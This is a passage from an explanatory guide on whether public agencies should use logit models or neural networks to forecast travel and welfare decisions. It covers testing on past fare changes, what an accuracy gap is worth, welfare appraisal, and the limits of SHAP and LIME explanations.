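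If the analyst has surveys from different years, they can fit the models to an older survey and test them on a newer one. The gap between the surveys should be about as long as the period the agency wants to forecast. Comparing each model with a version refitted to the newer survey shows how much accuracy the model lost through age. This test can still miss a causal error. The hotel model would pass it easily, because the hotel sets its prices the same way every year.

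Holding out a range of prices tests extrapolation more directly. The analyst might fit the models to trips with fares below $2.25 and test them on trips with higher fares. This works only if little else differs between the two groups. A model fitted to the hotel's low-season nights would correctly estimate that each extra $10 reduces the number of filled rooms by two. But it would predict 30 filled rooms at $200 in high season, when the true number was 90, and the analyst might reject it for missing the effect of the season. Routes on either side of an old fare boundary would make a better comparison, if the trips and passengers are otherwise similar.

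The test closest to the council's question is to forecast the effect of a past policy change:

1. Set aside all data from after the change.
2. Fit both models to the earlier data, with equal effort.
3. Record each model's forecast before looking at the outcome.
4. Compare the forecast change with the actual change, after subtracting any change on similar routes where the policy stayed the same.

The comparison should use the change in ridership, because a model can forecast the level closely and still miss the effect of a fare rise. Suppose a fare rise reduced ridership from 500 to 480. One model had estimated 490 riders before the rise and forecast 470 after it. Its forecast was 10 riders too low, but it correctly predicted the fall of 20. Another model gave 485 both before and after. Its forecast was 5 riders too high, but a council that relied on it would have concluded that fares have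 no effect.

One correct forecast is limited evidence because errors can cancel out, as they partly did in the forecast McFadden's team made for the Bay Area railway. Testing the models on several past fare changes gives better evidence. The analyst can also follow Gechter and colleagues and estimate how the decision each model would have led to would have turned out. If the city has never changed its fares, it could change them for a few months on randomly chosen routes and compare both models' predictions with the effect of the change.

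## Working out what the accuracy gap is worth

Suppose a neural network has passed these tests and is still slightly more accurate than the logit. The agency must now decide whether the extra accuracy is worth using a model that nobody can read. The analyst should translate the gap into outcomes, because 30 more people helped is much easier to weigh against a month of staff training than two percentage points of accuracy.

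### Errors that change a decision

A model's error matters only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a council will cut the bus fare if doing so would attract at least 30 new riders per 1,000 travellers. The logit forecasts 37, the network forecasts 45, and the true figure is 45. The network is more accurate, but the council would cut the fare with either model. If the council required 40 new riders, the logit's error would lead it to keep the old fare. The network would then be worth what the council would lose by making the wrong decision.

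The same is true of decisions about individuals. If an office visits everyone whose risk is above 50%, it treats risks of 70% and 95% alike. The analyst can therefore run both models on the same past cases and examine only those where they would have led to different decisions.

When a decision depends on a total, errors about individuals may cancel out. Suppose 1,000 travellers each have a 50% chance of taking the bus, independently, and a model gives that probability for each. Any guess about a single traveller will be wrong half the time, but the number of riders will be within about 31 of the forecast 500 in 95% of cases.

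Errors that shift every traveller's prediction in the same direction do not cancel when the predictions are added up. If the model overstates each of 1,000 travellers' chances of riding by five percentage points, its forecast will be 50 riders too high. A council that needs only total ridership should therefore decide whether to pay for a neural network by how much it reduces these shared errors, rather than by how well it predicts who will ride.

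### The price of choosing the simple model

In this invented example, an office can screen 1,000 people a year to find those who need help. Each model ranks everyone in the area, and the office screens the top 1,000. It finds 400 people who need help if it uses the simple model and 430 if it uses the complex one.

Most of the people listed would be on both lists. Suppose 900 are, and 370 of them need help. The choice of model then affects only the other 100 places, where the simple model finds 30 people who need help and the complex model finds 60.

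The office could also find 30 more people by going further down the simple model's list. If 30% of the next people on the list need help, this would take about 100 more screenings (30 / 0.3). At $50 each, the screenings would cost $5,000 a year, which is what the office would pay to make up for the simple model's lower accuracy. The office should choose the simple model if the complex one would cost over $5,000 a year more to run, check and explain.

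The calculation has to use the 30% rate for the next people on the list. The model puts the people most likely to need help at the top, so the 40% rate for the first 1,000 would give only 75 extra screenings, which is too few. The rate usually keeps falling further down the list, so a gap twice as large takes more than twice as many extra screenings to close. The office can estimate the rate for the next people by screening a small random sample of those just below the cut-off.

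The 30 extra people may not be the ones the complex model would have found. If the simple model ranks people without employment records too low, 100 more screenings might not reach any of them. The office might then prefer the complex model even if the totals were equal.

A complex model may also take longer to build, and people go without help in the meantime. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) shows with a simulated programme that waiting for better predictions can reduce the total benefit, especially when inequality is high or the budget is large.

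### Better predictions or more places

An agency with money to spare can improve its predictions or help more people. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares these options with a measure called the prediction-access ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from helping more people / gain from better predictions

In Perdomo's basic model, a programme gives its places to the people with the highest predicted benefit. If benefits follow a bell curve and the programme serves less than half the population, the average benefit per member of the population is:

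benefit = a × m + r × s × h(a)

Here a is the share of people the programme can serve, m is the average benefit of a place, and s is the standard deviation of the benefits, which measures how much they vary. r is the correlation between predicted and actual benefits, and h(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off for getting a place. The programme would achieve a × m by choosing people at random. Prediction adds the rest, which is small if everyone benefits about equally.

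When a programme is small and the average benefit is small compared with the variation in benefits, the ratio is roughly r / a. Suppose a programme serves 2% of people (a = 0.02) and r is 0.2, so the model explains 4% of the variation in benefits. The rough formula gives a ratio of 10, and the full formula gives about 8. Serving 3% of people instead of 2% would therefore add about eight times as much benefit as raising r from 0.20 to 0.21. Expansion is the better investment unless it costs over eight times as much as improving the model.

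The ratio makes expansion look cheap partly because of its units. It compares raising the share of people served from 2% to 3%, which makes the programme 50% larger, with raising the correlation from 0.20 to 0.21, which is only a 5% improvement. If a more complex model raised r to 0.25, the agency could match it by serving 2.6% of people with the simple model. That is only six more people per 1,000, but 30% more places to pay for. An agency needs actual costs before it can draw any conclusion from the ratio.

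When the benefit is all or nothing, such as graduating on time, the ratio is usually even higher for small programmes. Perdomo concludes that such a programme should generally expand until it can serve about as many people as would benefit before concentrating on prediction. By this account, a predictor is good enough once spending more on something else would do more good than spending it on better prediction.

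Perdomo limits these conclusions to programmes that mostly help the people they reach and whose costs the planner knows. He also expects better predictions to come mainly from collecting more information about people, not from changing the algorithm. An agency choosing between two models of the same data should therefore use the gain in r measured in its own tests, which may be small.

Rough predictions can also be enough to allocate places well. In experiments with real data, *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) found that adding a single unit to the budget brought an allocation based on rough estimates close to the best possible one.

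### Long-term unemployment in Germany

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) applies the ratio to finding people at risk of long-term unemployment. It measures a model's value by the share of the worst-off people whom an employment office would screen, and the model's accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains.

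Their theory implies that better prediction is most valuable when a model explains almost nothing or almost everything. In between, more screening usually does more good. For example, if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the office cannot screen more people than are at risk, a small increase in capacity is worth at least as much as an equal increase in R². (This holds when between 3% and 50% of people are at risk.)

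The researchers tested this on German administrative records of 553,980 periods of unemployment among 274,515 jobseekers. They trained a model on periods that began in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on those that began in 2015, as an office would have to in practice. The model was CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, so it is opaque but not a neural network. Its predictions of how long each person would stay unemployed had an R² of only 0.15.

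About 15% of the periods of unemployment lasted over a year, which is the German definition of long-term unemployment. An office that screened the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would have reached 28% of these cases. Screening 25% would have reached 56%, and reaching three-quarters would have required screening about 40%.

The researchers then compared screening ten percentage points more jobseekers with raising R² by 0.1. With the CatBoost model, the extra capacity was worth more across a wide range of starting points. With random selection, better prediction was worth more once the office could screen at least 10% of jobseekers. In AIhub's *The value of prediction in identifying the worst-off* (2025), an interview about the study, Fischer-Abaigar said that extra capacity tended to be more valuable than better prediction even more often in the German data than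 in the theory. But adding ten points doubles the work of an office that screens 10% of jobseekers.

The study also compared CatBoost with a decision tree that uses at most four questions about each person and fits on one sheet of paper, so caseworkers could follow it easily. The tree's R² was 5% lower, which apparently means about 0.10 instead of 0.15, a loss of a third of the variation that CatBoost explained. But the tree's value, measured by the worst-off people it identified, was only 1% to 8% lower. Reporting only R² would have made the tree look much worse than it was for this purpose.

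Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues restate the difference as the extra screenings the tree would need to match CatBoost. Their other results allow a rough estimate. Between capacities of 10% and 25%, each extra percentage point of capacity reached about 1.9 more of every 100 long-term unemployed people. If the tree gained at a similar rate, closing a gap of one to eight points would take about half a point to four points of capacity. For an office that screens 20% of jobseekers, four points would mean a fifth more screenings. The extra screenings would cost little at the lower end of this range, but an office with expensive screenings might choose CatBoost at the upper end.

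This way of measuring value counts the people an office reaches but does not measure whether screening helps them find work, and it treats screening someone who does not need it as harmless. CatBoost was also better at distinguishing the longer periods of unemployment, which would matter more to an office that prioritized the most severe cases.

### Where more information pays

The follow-up by Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), *Empirically Understanding the Value of Prediction in Allocation*, provides software that lets agencies make such comparisons with their own data and costs. It first estimates the value of using prediction at all. If a German office could screen 100 of every 1,000 jobseekers, random selection would find 15 of the 150 people at risk, a model like the one in the earlier study would find 42, and perfect predictions would find 100.

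The researchers then looked at jobseekers over 35 whose records lacked information about their last job, who made up about 3% of cases. A caseworker could interview each of them for an hour to get the missing information, or spend the same hours screening more people at four hours each. The interviews would have to reduce the model's error for this group by at least 20% to be as useful as the extra screenings. That would make predictions for the group more accurate than average, since a 17% reduction would be enough to match the average.

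Interviewing only the group members close to the cut-off was much more promising. The error would then have to fall by less than 5%, because better information about these people is more likely to change whether the office screens them. An agency worried about a simple model's errors could likewise collect more information on borderline cases instead of replacing the model. However, the researchers simulated better predictions by moving each one part of the way towards the true outcome, and real interviews might not improve them so evenly.

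Their other case study concerns cash payments to poor households in Ethiopia. Many countries estimate a household's poverty with a simple model based on a short survey, and unsurveyed households cannot receive payments. Using data on 4,694 households from 2015, the researchers simulated a programme that paid each household $100 a year, adjusted for local prices. At $13 per survey, surveying all 27.3 million Ethiopian households would cost about $355 million, enough to fund 3.5 million payments.

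The best way to divide the money depended on how the researchers valued a payment. One method counted every payment to a household with below-average consumption as equally good. The other gave more weight to poorer households, using a formula that is standard in development economics:

value = [1 / w² − 1 / (w + 100)²] / 2

Here w is the household's annual consumption. A payment to a household living on $500 is worth about seven times as much as one to a household living on $1,000. Both households are below the Ethiopian average of about $1,250, so the method that treats all poor households alike would not distinguish between them.

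Giving more weight to the poorest made accurate targeting more valuable and justified spending a larger share of the budget on surveys. With either method, programmes with budgets below about $1.5 billion did best by surveying some households and spending the rest of the budget on payments, while larger programmes did best by surveying everyone. An agency therefore needs to decide how much more it values helping the poorest before it can work out what accuracy is worth.

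### When averages are enough

Before choosing between two models, an agency can ask whether it needs predictions about individuals at all. It could instead rank schools by average income, and that list would be easier to understand than any logistic regression. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares two ways of spending a fixed budget. An agency can pay for predictions and help the individuals who seem worst off, or it can give the money to the worst-off schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods and let local staff distribute it.

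In their simplest case, the units are spaced evenly from worst off to best off, and the staff of each chosen unit help everyone in it. Averages are then sure to do at least as well as perfect individual predictions if:

p ≥ w × [1 − g × (1 − b)]

The variable p is the share of the budget spent on predictions, and w is the share of the population too well off to get the full benefit. The variable b is the budget as a share of the cost of helping everyone, and g measures how much the units differ on a scale from 0 to 1.

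Suppose half the population is too well off to benefit fully, and the budget covers 10% of the cost of helping everyone. If the well-off share ranges from 10% in the poorest unit to 90% in the richest, the difference, g, is 0.8, and using unit averages works at least as well as individual predictions once the predictions cost 14% of the budget. If the share ranges from 40% to 60%, g is 0.2, and predictions would have to cost 41% of the budget before averages worked as well. Individual predictions are most useful when the units are similar, because a unit's average is then a poor guide to who needs help.

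The researchers illustrated this with American school districts, using household income to represent welfare. Averages did better in the Los Angeles area and New York, and individual predictions did better in Utah, where inequality between districts was about a quarter of New York's. But the researchers assumed that predictions would use 20% of the budget, and a large agency that already holds the data might pay far less.

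Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, reached a different conclusion about visits to tenants at risk of eviction. They assumed that a visit reduces the chance of eviction by 30% and budgeted enough for each method to cover every property in three neighbourhoods of St. Louis County. Visiting the properties a model flagged would prevent an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 if caseworkers visited every property in the neighbourhoods with the most evictions.

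This is partly because Shirali and colleagues generally assume that local staff can recognise most of the best-off people and skip them without spending resources on them. A caseworker going door to door doesn't have the knowledge that a teacher may have about which pupils are doing well. The risk of eviction was also less concentrated than one might expect from St. Louis's reputation for segregation. In the county, about 25% of the flagged properties had an eviction case in the three months studied, compared with 0.5% of the others, so visiting everyone wasted a lot of time. An agency should find out what its local staff already know before relying on averages.

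### Pricing false alarms against misses

The extra screenings in the invented example make up for lower accuracy only if a false alarm does no harm beyond the unneeded screening. In other settings, a false alarm can do more harm. For example, people on a job training course have less time to look for work, so someone who would soon have found a job may be worse off for taking part.

In their follow-up, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a programme with training places for 1% of German jobseekers and varied how much harm unnecessary training did. When it did no harm, adding places was better than improving predictions. As the harm grew relative to the benefit, the gain from extra places shrank and eventually became a loss, while better predictions became more valuable. In one comparison, reducing prediction error by 4% did as much good as halving the harm. The advice to expand capacity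 first can therefore be wrong even for a very small programme.

Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in medical research in 2006, puts false alarms and correct finds on one scale. The decision-maker first states the lowest probability of need, t, at which they would act. Someone who would act at 10% accepts nine false alarms for each person found, so one false alarm costs a ninth of what a find is worth. The model's net benefit is:

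net benefit = correct finds − false alarms × t / (1 − t)

Each miss means one fewer find for the office. Analysts usually divide the result by the number of people in the data, but whole numbers are easier to follow. The table applies the formula to the office that screens 1,000 people.

| Lowest probability at which the office would act | Cost of a false alarm, in finds | Simple model, 1,000 screenings | Simple model, 1,100 screenings | Complex model, 1,000 screenings |
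|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 333 | 356 | 367 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 143 | 143 | 186 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0 | −17 | 50 |

With 1,100 screenings, the simple model finds as many people as the complex one but raises 100 more false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, the extra screenings close two-thirds of the gap in net benefit. At 30%, they leave net benefit unchanged, because the benefit of finding 30 more people exactly equals the harm of 70 more false alarms. At 40%, they reduce net benefit, and the office would do better to shorten the simple model's list.

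People often disagree about the right threshold, so analysts plot each model's net benefit over a range of them. At each threshold, the model flags everyone whose predicted probability is higher, so poor calibration lowers its net benefit. If one model has a higher net benefit at every threshold the decision-makers consider reasonable, they don't need to agree on a single one. The curve leaves out the cost of building and explaining the models, which the agency has to weigh separately.

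### When a small gap is worth a lot

A small accuracy gap can also be worth a lot when an agency makes many decisions. If a tax authority handles 20 million returns a year, a gap of 0.1 percentage points means 20,000 more mistakes a year with the less accurate model. If each mistake costs $200 to correct, the more accurate model saves $4 million a year, which would pay for a lot of documentation and testing.

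In other cases, each error is very expensive. Suppose a complex model would find one more dangerous bridge a year than a simple model would. If an undetected dangerous bridge has a one in ten chance of collapsing, and a collapse would cost $50 million, finding it is worth $5 million.

The agency might still find the bridge for less money by inspecting more of the bridges on the simple model's list. If one in 500 of the next bridges on that list is dangerous, finding one would take about 500 more inspections. At $2,000 each, they would cost $1 million, so the agency should pay no more than that for the complex model's extra accuracy. But if there are no more inspectors to hire, the extra accuracy is worth the full $5 million.

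## Getting answers that policymakers can act on

A council considering a higher bus fare will want to know how many passengers it would lose, who would pay, and whether the gains would outweigh the losses in dollars. A model's log loss doesn't answer these questions. An analyst can answer them with either a logit model or a neural network, but the methods differ, and so do the errors they are prone to.

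### What a $1 fare rise would do

In the car-and-bus example, half the travellers take the bus at a $2 fare. If the city raises the bus fare to $3, the bus's utility falls from −1.50 to −1.65, while the car's stays at −1.50:

P(bus) = exp(−1.65) / [exp(−1.50) + exp(−1.65)] = 0.463

The bus share falls from 50% to about 46.3%. For every 1,000 travellers, the city loses about 37 of its 500 passengers, and its revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,389.

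Planners often want the fare elasticity, which is the percentage change in demand for a 1% change in the fare, because they can compare it between cities. In a logit it is:

elasticity = cost coefficient × fare × (1 − probability of taking the bus)

At the $2 fare, the elasticity is −0.15 × 2 × 0.5 = −0.15, so a 10% fare rise would lose about 1.5% of passengers. At a $4 fare, the same model gives −0.34, because 1% of the fare is more money and fewer people still take the bus. A council told only that the elasticity is −0.15 may wrongly apply it to other fares.

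The 463 people who stay on the bus each lose $1. The 37 who switch to driving lose less than that, since they could have stayed and paid the extra dollar. The British Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025), which a newer edition has since replaced, counts their average loss as half the price change. This "rule of a half" gives:

change in travellers' benefit = ½ × (trips before + trips after) × (cost before − cost after)

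Here the rule gives ½ × (500 + 463) × (2 − 3), a loss to travellers of about $481. The city gains $389, which is $92 less than travellers lose. A full appraisal would also count any savings from running fewer buses and the extra traffic from 37 more cars. The rule treats the demand curve as a straight line, which causes little error for a $1 change. The department warns that the rule can be inaccurate for large changes. It also can't be used for a new tram line, which has no "cost before".

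A single total does not show who bears the loss. The Department for Transport advises that if a group matters to the policy, analysts must design both the forecasting model and the benefit calculation from the start to separate out that group. A council cannot use the logit with two coefficients to find out whether poorer passengers would suffer more, because the model assumes that everyone is equally sensitive to cost.

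### What a saved minute is worth in an appraisal

Many transport projects save time instead of money, so an appraisal needs a price for an hour. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation from the US Department of Transportation to grant applicants, uses the example of a level crossing where trains delay 1,000 cars a day by an average of two minutes. A bridge would remove the delay:

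annual saving = 2/60 hours × 1,000 cars × 1.52 people per car × $21.80 an hour × 365 days = $403,155

The $21.80 applies to local personal travel. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a federal value of $28.20 for personal travel between cities and notes that waiting time counts double.

In this example the value of time hardly affects the result, because seven people have died at the crossing in ten years and preventing those deaths is worth $9.59 million a year. With future amounts discounted at 7% a year, ten years of benefits come to 1.40 times the project's cost, and halving the value of time would reduce that only to 1.38. But if a bus lane saved only time, halving the value of time would halve its benefits. USDOT gives its top rating to projects whose benefits are at least twice their costs, so an error in the value of time could change the bus lane's rating.

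In the invented logit, time is worth $12 an hour, but an agency applying for this grant would normally use the official $21.80. The agency's own model has to estimate the number of travellers and the minutes they save, which a neural network could do. Someone still has to estimate the official value. The Department for Transport bases its values on research from 2015 that asked people to choose between hypothetical journeys.

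The department uses national average values of time for commuting and leisure trips, even though it knows that values differ. Richer people will pay more to save an hour, so valuing each person's time separately would steer investment towards rich areas. A network that estimates a value for each traveller is therefore of limited use in an appraisal, although it may still improve the forecast of who will travel. The department also asks analysts to test how results change when the value of time is raised or lowered by 25% for commuting and 60% for other personal trips. If two models' values of time differ by less than this, the difference is a poor reason to prefer one of them.

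### Getting the same figures from a network

An analyst can find out how a network's predictions respond to the fare, even though the network has no cost coefficient to read. To estimate the effect of the $1 rise, the analyst takes a representative sample of travellers, runs the network with the fare at $2, and adds up everyone's probability of taking the bus. The analyst then changes the fare to $3 in every record, runs the network again, and subtracts the first total from the second. To see who would stop taking the bus, the analyst does the same sums separately for each income group.

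For very small changes, the analyst can use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. The software that trains networks can calculate them directly. The elasticity is the fare gradient multiplied by the fare and divided by the probability. The value of travel time is the time gradient divided by the fare gradient.

The method gives the familiar answer when applied to the logit. At the $2 fare, an extra minute lowers the probability of taking the bus by 0.0075, and an extra dollar lowers it by 0.0375. Dividing the first by the second gives a value of time of $0.20 a minute, or $12 an hour.

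The benefit to travellers in dollars comes from all the options' utilities together:

benefit = ln(sum of the exponentials of the utilities) / utility of a dollar

The analyst calculates this before and after the policy and takes the difference. In the logit, the utility of a dollar is 0.15, which is the cost coefficient without its minus sign. The formula then gives a loss of $481 per 1,000 travellers, the same as the rule of a half. In a network, the utility of a dollar varies from person to person and comes from a gradient. If a person's gradient is close to zero or has the wrong sign, the dollar figure for that person will be absurd.

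### One survey and a hundred networks

Wang, Wang and Zhao say their study, first circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2020, was the first to work systematically through the full list of economic quantities. They used 8,418 choices from a survey in Singapore, where 2,073 people chose between walking, public transport, ride-hailing, driving and a self-driving car in hypothetical situations. They tested 100 network designs, then trained the most accurate one another 100 times on the same data.

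On average, the networks predicted 5 to 8 percentage points more choices correctly than a linear logit. But networks with nearly the same accuracy predicted very different responses to the cost of driving. In a run that got 60.2% of choices right, the predicted probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from $7 to $9. A council using that network would conclude that a $2 parking charge could stop almost everyone from driving. In another run, which got 58.6% right, the predicted probability of driving rose once the cost passed $25, a range with few records.

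The average of the 100 curves was much more believable. Driving fell mainly between $5 and $20 and rose only slightly after $25. Averaging works because the runs' errors partly cancel out. For example, the elasticity of public transport use with respect to its own cost averaged −4.3, with a standard deviation of 9.6 between runs. If the runs followed a bell curve, about a third of them would have had the wrong sign. The standard error of the average over 100 runs is a tenth of 9.6, or about 1.

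Averaging cannot remove an error that most of the runs share. Even the averaged network predicted that people would become less likely to use public transport as driving costs rose above $20, although some of those who give up driving should switch to it. The average fare elasticity of −4.3 is also doubtful, though Wang, Wang and Zhao call the average elasticities reasonable. Taken at face value, it means that a 10% fare rise would drive away about 43% of passengers. The figure averages individual elasticities, so people who hardly ever use public transport can greatly increase its size. To forecast ridership, the analyst should simulate the new fare and compare total ridership before and after the change.

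In a single run, the median value of time was about $27 an hour, close to the average American wage, but for a sizeable group it was negative, implying that they would pay to make their journeys longer. The researchers defend the median by comparing it with earlier studies, whose estimates range from 21% to 254% of the hourly wage. Any median between about $6 and $70 an hour would therefore have fallen within the range of earlier estimates.

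They also simulated a $1 cut in the cost of driving. The total benefit was about $520 according to the networks and $491 according to the logit, which the researchers take as a sign that the networks are consistent with the older method. The similar totals are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because the logit predicted nearly 50% more drivers than the networks did. A $1 cut is worth $1 to everyone who already drives, so the logit should have shown a clearly larger benefit for the same people.

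### What later work has changed

Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024) propose a score called behavioural regularity, which measures how often a network's predictions are plausible. In its strict form, it is the share of travellers for whom a slightly higher cost for an option lowers the predicted probability that they choose it. A logit with a negative cost coefficient scores 100%. Penalising wrong responses during training raised the score by about 6 percentage points in a large sample and 20 in a small one.

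Newer designs still have the problem. *DeepLogit* examined route choices on 1,000 journeys in which the traveller had not taken the fastest route. For trips under 40 minutes, two of its networks predicted that a route would attract more people if it took longer. Another predicted that a route would attract more people if its fare rose, for fares just above the S$0.92 minimum, where an operator might well want to raise prices.

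In *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report similar faults in tabular foundation models. These are large networks trained in advance on many tables of data, so they can make predictions from a new table without further training. They predict choices accurately, but they sometimes predict that demand will rise with price, and the values of time they imply are often negative or implausible.

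*Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that treating choice as a general classification problem makes it difficult or impossible to get reliable elasticities, values of time or measures of welfare. That seems right for estimates for one traveller from one neural network, but it is too strong for market shares averaged over many runs, which Wang, Wang and Zhao found to be stable and close to the true shares.

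An agency can check a network's behaviour without seeing inside it. The audit that Wang, Sun and colleagues designed needs only the model's predictions:

1. Raise an option's cost by 1% of its range in the data, for each traveller in turn, and record how often its probability falls.
2. Calculate the value of time for each traveller and look for negative or extreme results.
3. Where some travellers cannot use an option, check that the model gives it a probability of zero for them.

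A city could run this audit on a model from a consultant who will not disclose the code. It should repeat the cost test with a change as large as the one it is planning, because a network that makes plausible predictions for a two-cent increase can make implausible ones for a one-dollar increase. Passing the audit would not show that the predicted response is the right size or that it measures cause and effect.

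### What SHAP and LIME calculate

Software for explaining neural networks usually offers SHAP or LIME, which answer questions that are easy to confuse with the council's.

SHAP divides the difference between one person's prediction and a baseline among the inputs. Suppose the baseline is the original traveller, with a $2 fare and a 40-minute bus trip, and the analyst wants to explain the prediction for someone with a $4 fare and a 20-minute trip. The car's time and cost are the same for both. The logit gives these probabilities of taking the bus:

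| Fare | Bus time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 40 minutes | 50.0% |
| $4 | 40 minutes | 42.6% |
| $2 | 20 minutes | 64.6% |
| $4 | 20 minutes | 57.4% |

Changing the fare lowers the probability by 7.4 points if it is done before changing the time, and by about 7.1 points if it is done after. SHAP averages the two, so the fare's contribution is −7.3 points. The same calculation gives +14.7 points for the shorter trip, and the two contributions add up to the rise from 50.0% to 57.4%. In practice, the baseline is usually an average over many people. With dozens of inputs, the software has to sample the possible orders in which to change them.

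LIME looks at how the model behaves near one person:

1. Make many copies of the person's record with slightly different values.
2. Get the model's prediction for each copy.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum to these predictions, counting the copies most like the original more heavily.
4. Report the coefficients of the weighted sum as the explanation.

For the original traveller, LIME would estimate that each extra dollar lowers the probability of taking the bus by a little under 4 points. This is much closer to what the council wants, but the estimate depends on how much the copies vary. In the Singapore run where driving collapsed between $7 and $9, copies that stayed well below $7 might show almost no effect of cost, while more varied copies would show a huge one. In the run where driving fell and then rose again after $25, a straight line fitted around $25 could average the fall and the rise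 into no effect. The analyst would then wrongly report that cost doesn't matter to the model, when it strongly affects the predictions.

Both methods can also misrepresent a model by running it on data for people who could not exist. If the software changes distance but not travel time, it may create a 40-mile bus trip that takes five minutes. The training data contained no such trip, so the network's prediction for it is close to arbitrary, but that prediction still goes into the explanation.

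### Why an important input may not be a lever

Suppose SHAP ranks the inputs to a network by their average contribution, and the top three are age, distance to work and owning a monthly bus pass. The council can't change anyone's age, and it could change distances to work only over decades. It could give away passes, but people buy passes because they already ride the bus. Owning a pass may therefore be an excellent predictor of riding, while getting one free may have much less effect on whether someone rides.

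SHAP values can also make a policy variable with a large effect look unimportant. If every passenger now pays $2, the fare cannot explain why predictions differ between people, so its SHAP value is zero for everybody. Yet in the logit, a $1 rise would still lose 37 passengers per 1,000 travellers. For the person with the $4 fare, the SHAP value of −7.3 points compares that fare with $2. It does not measure the effect of a rise to $5, which would lower the probability by another 3.7 points.

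An analyst who wants to advise on a fare should therefore change the fare in the model and report the result, with the spread across training runs. SHAP and LIME are better suited to finding faults, such as a network relying on a survey ID number. If the model is wrong, the council would still get a wrong forecast, even with a perfectly faithful explanation.

### Checking what a network has learned

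In the Delft University of Technology doctoral thesis *Trustworthy and Explainable Artificial Neural Networks for Choice Behaviour Analysis*, Alwosheel (2020) adapts two methods from image recognition to check neural networks that predict travel choices.

The first method builds a prototypical example of the people who choose each option. The analyst starts with an invented traveller and repeatedly adjusts the inputs to raise the network's score for, say, the bus. The result is the traveller the network most strongly associates with the bus. If this person faces a high bus fare and a cheap, quick drive, the network has learned the effect of cost or travel time backwards. A transport planner with no training in machine learning could spot that. Alwosheel also checks the results against discrete choice models.

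The other method, layer-wise relevance propagation, explains individual predictions. It starts with the network's score for an option and works backwards, dividing each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, until every input has a share. For a photograph, these shares form a heat map of the pixels that mattered. Alwosheel uses simulated choices to work out how to read the shares when the inputs are times and costs, then examines real travellers, some picked at random and others selected using a logit model and the network together.

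Using a logit to choose the cases is a good idea for an agency with little time. If the logit gives a traveller a 20% chance of taking the bus and the network gives 80%, at least one of them is badly wrong about that person, and the explanation may show which. But a network can pass both checks and still predict the effect of a fare change badly, so the analyst also has to simulate the policy. The prototype shows only where the network's score is highest, and relevance shares, like SHAP values, explain a prediction under existing conditions.

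### When clear coefficients are clearly wrong

Supporters of neural networks can fairly object that a logit's coefficients are easy to read whether or not they are right. The Singapore study contains a striking example. These are the market shares in its test data:

| Option | Actual | Linear logit | Average of 100 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 44.5% | 68.6% | 46.9% |
| Public transport | 23.9% | 23.1% | 23.4% |
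| Self-driving car | 11.2% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Ride-hailing | 10.8% | 1.3% | 10.2% |
| Walking | 9.5% | 4.8% | 9.0% |

A city that used this logit to plan for ride-hailing would have expected about an eighth of the real demand. But a logit with a constant for each option should predict shares close to the true ones, as the one fitted to the Swiss survey probably did. The 24-point error therefore suggests a fault in this model's equation or fitting, not a limit of logit models in general. Wang, Wang and Zhao say they did not try to improve on the linear equation. Anyone who compared the predicted and actual shares would have seen the problem at once.

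Other mistakes are much harder to see. Suppose low-income travellers are five times as sensitive to cost as everyone else, but the analyst fits a single cost coefficient to both groups. Each group has 500 people, half of whom take the bus, and the time coefficient is −0.03 for everyone.

| Travellers | Cost coefficient | Value of time | Riders lost after a $1 fare rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 on low incomes | −0.25 | $7.20 an hour | 31 |
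| 500 on higher incomes | −0.05 | $36.00 an hour | 6 |
| All 1,000, with a single coefficient | −0.15 | $12.00 an hour | 37 |

The single coefficient has the right sign and a believable size, and it gives the right total. But it implies that the two groups would leave the bus in equal numbers, when more than four-fifths of those leaving have low incomes. It also understates the value of time. The true average is $21.60 an hour, so a project that saved each of these people a minute would be worth $360, but the logit would value it at $200.

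If an analyst sees that the cost coefficient has the wrong sign and keeps revising the equation until it is negative, or uses software that forces it to be negative, the final sign is no longer evidence that the model is right. The combined model that Wang, Sun and colleagues propose keeps the logit's value of time exactly, so it would also keep any error in that value.

Several checks can reveal a wrong equation before the council sees the results:

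- Compare predicted and actual shares within groups, such as low-income travellers who face high fares. In the example above, a logit with a single coefficient would predict too many bus passengers among them.
- Add a plausible term, such as a separate cost coefficient for each income group or a squared term for time. If the loss on unseen data falls noticeably, the simpler equation was missing something.
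- Refit the model without one of the options, leaving out the people who chose it. If the logit formula is right, the remaining coefficients should change by no more than chance would explain.
- Plot the logit's response to the fare beside the average response of many networks. Where they disagree and there are plenty of records, look for a missing curve or group.

These checks show how much the answer depends on the analyst's equation. If adding one reasonable term moves the estimated value of time from $12 to $20 an hour, the analyst should give the council both figures and explain why they differ. The checks would not expose a hidden cause, like the trade fairs that raise both hotel prices and occupancy, because finding one requires evidence from an actual change in price.

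## Checking that the people who decide understand the model

Whether someone can read and check a model depends on the reader as well as the model. In the car-and-bus logit, the cost coefficient is −0.15. An analyst knows that this is the change in utility per dollar, but a councillor may think that each extra dollar on the fare loses 15% of passengers, when a rise from $2 to $3 loses about 7%.

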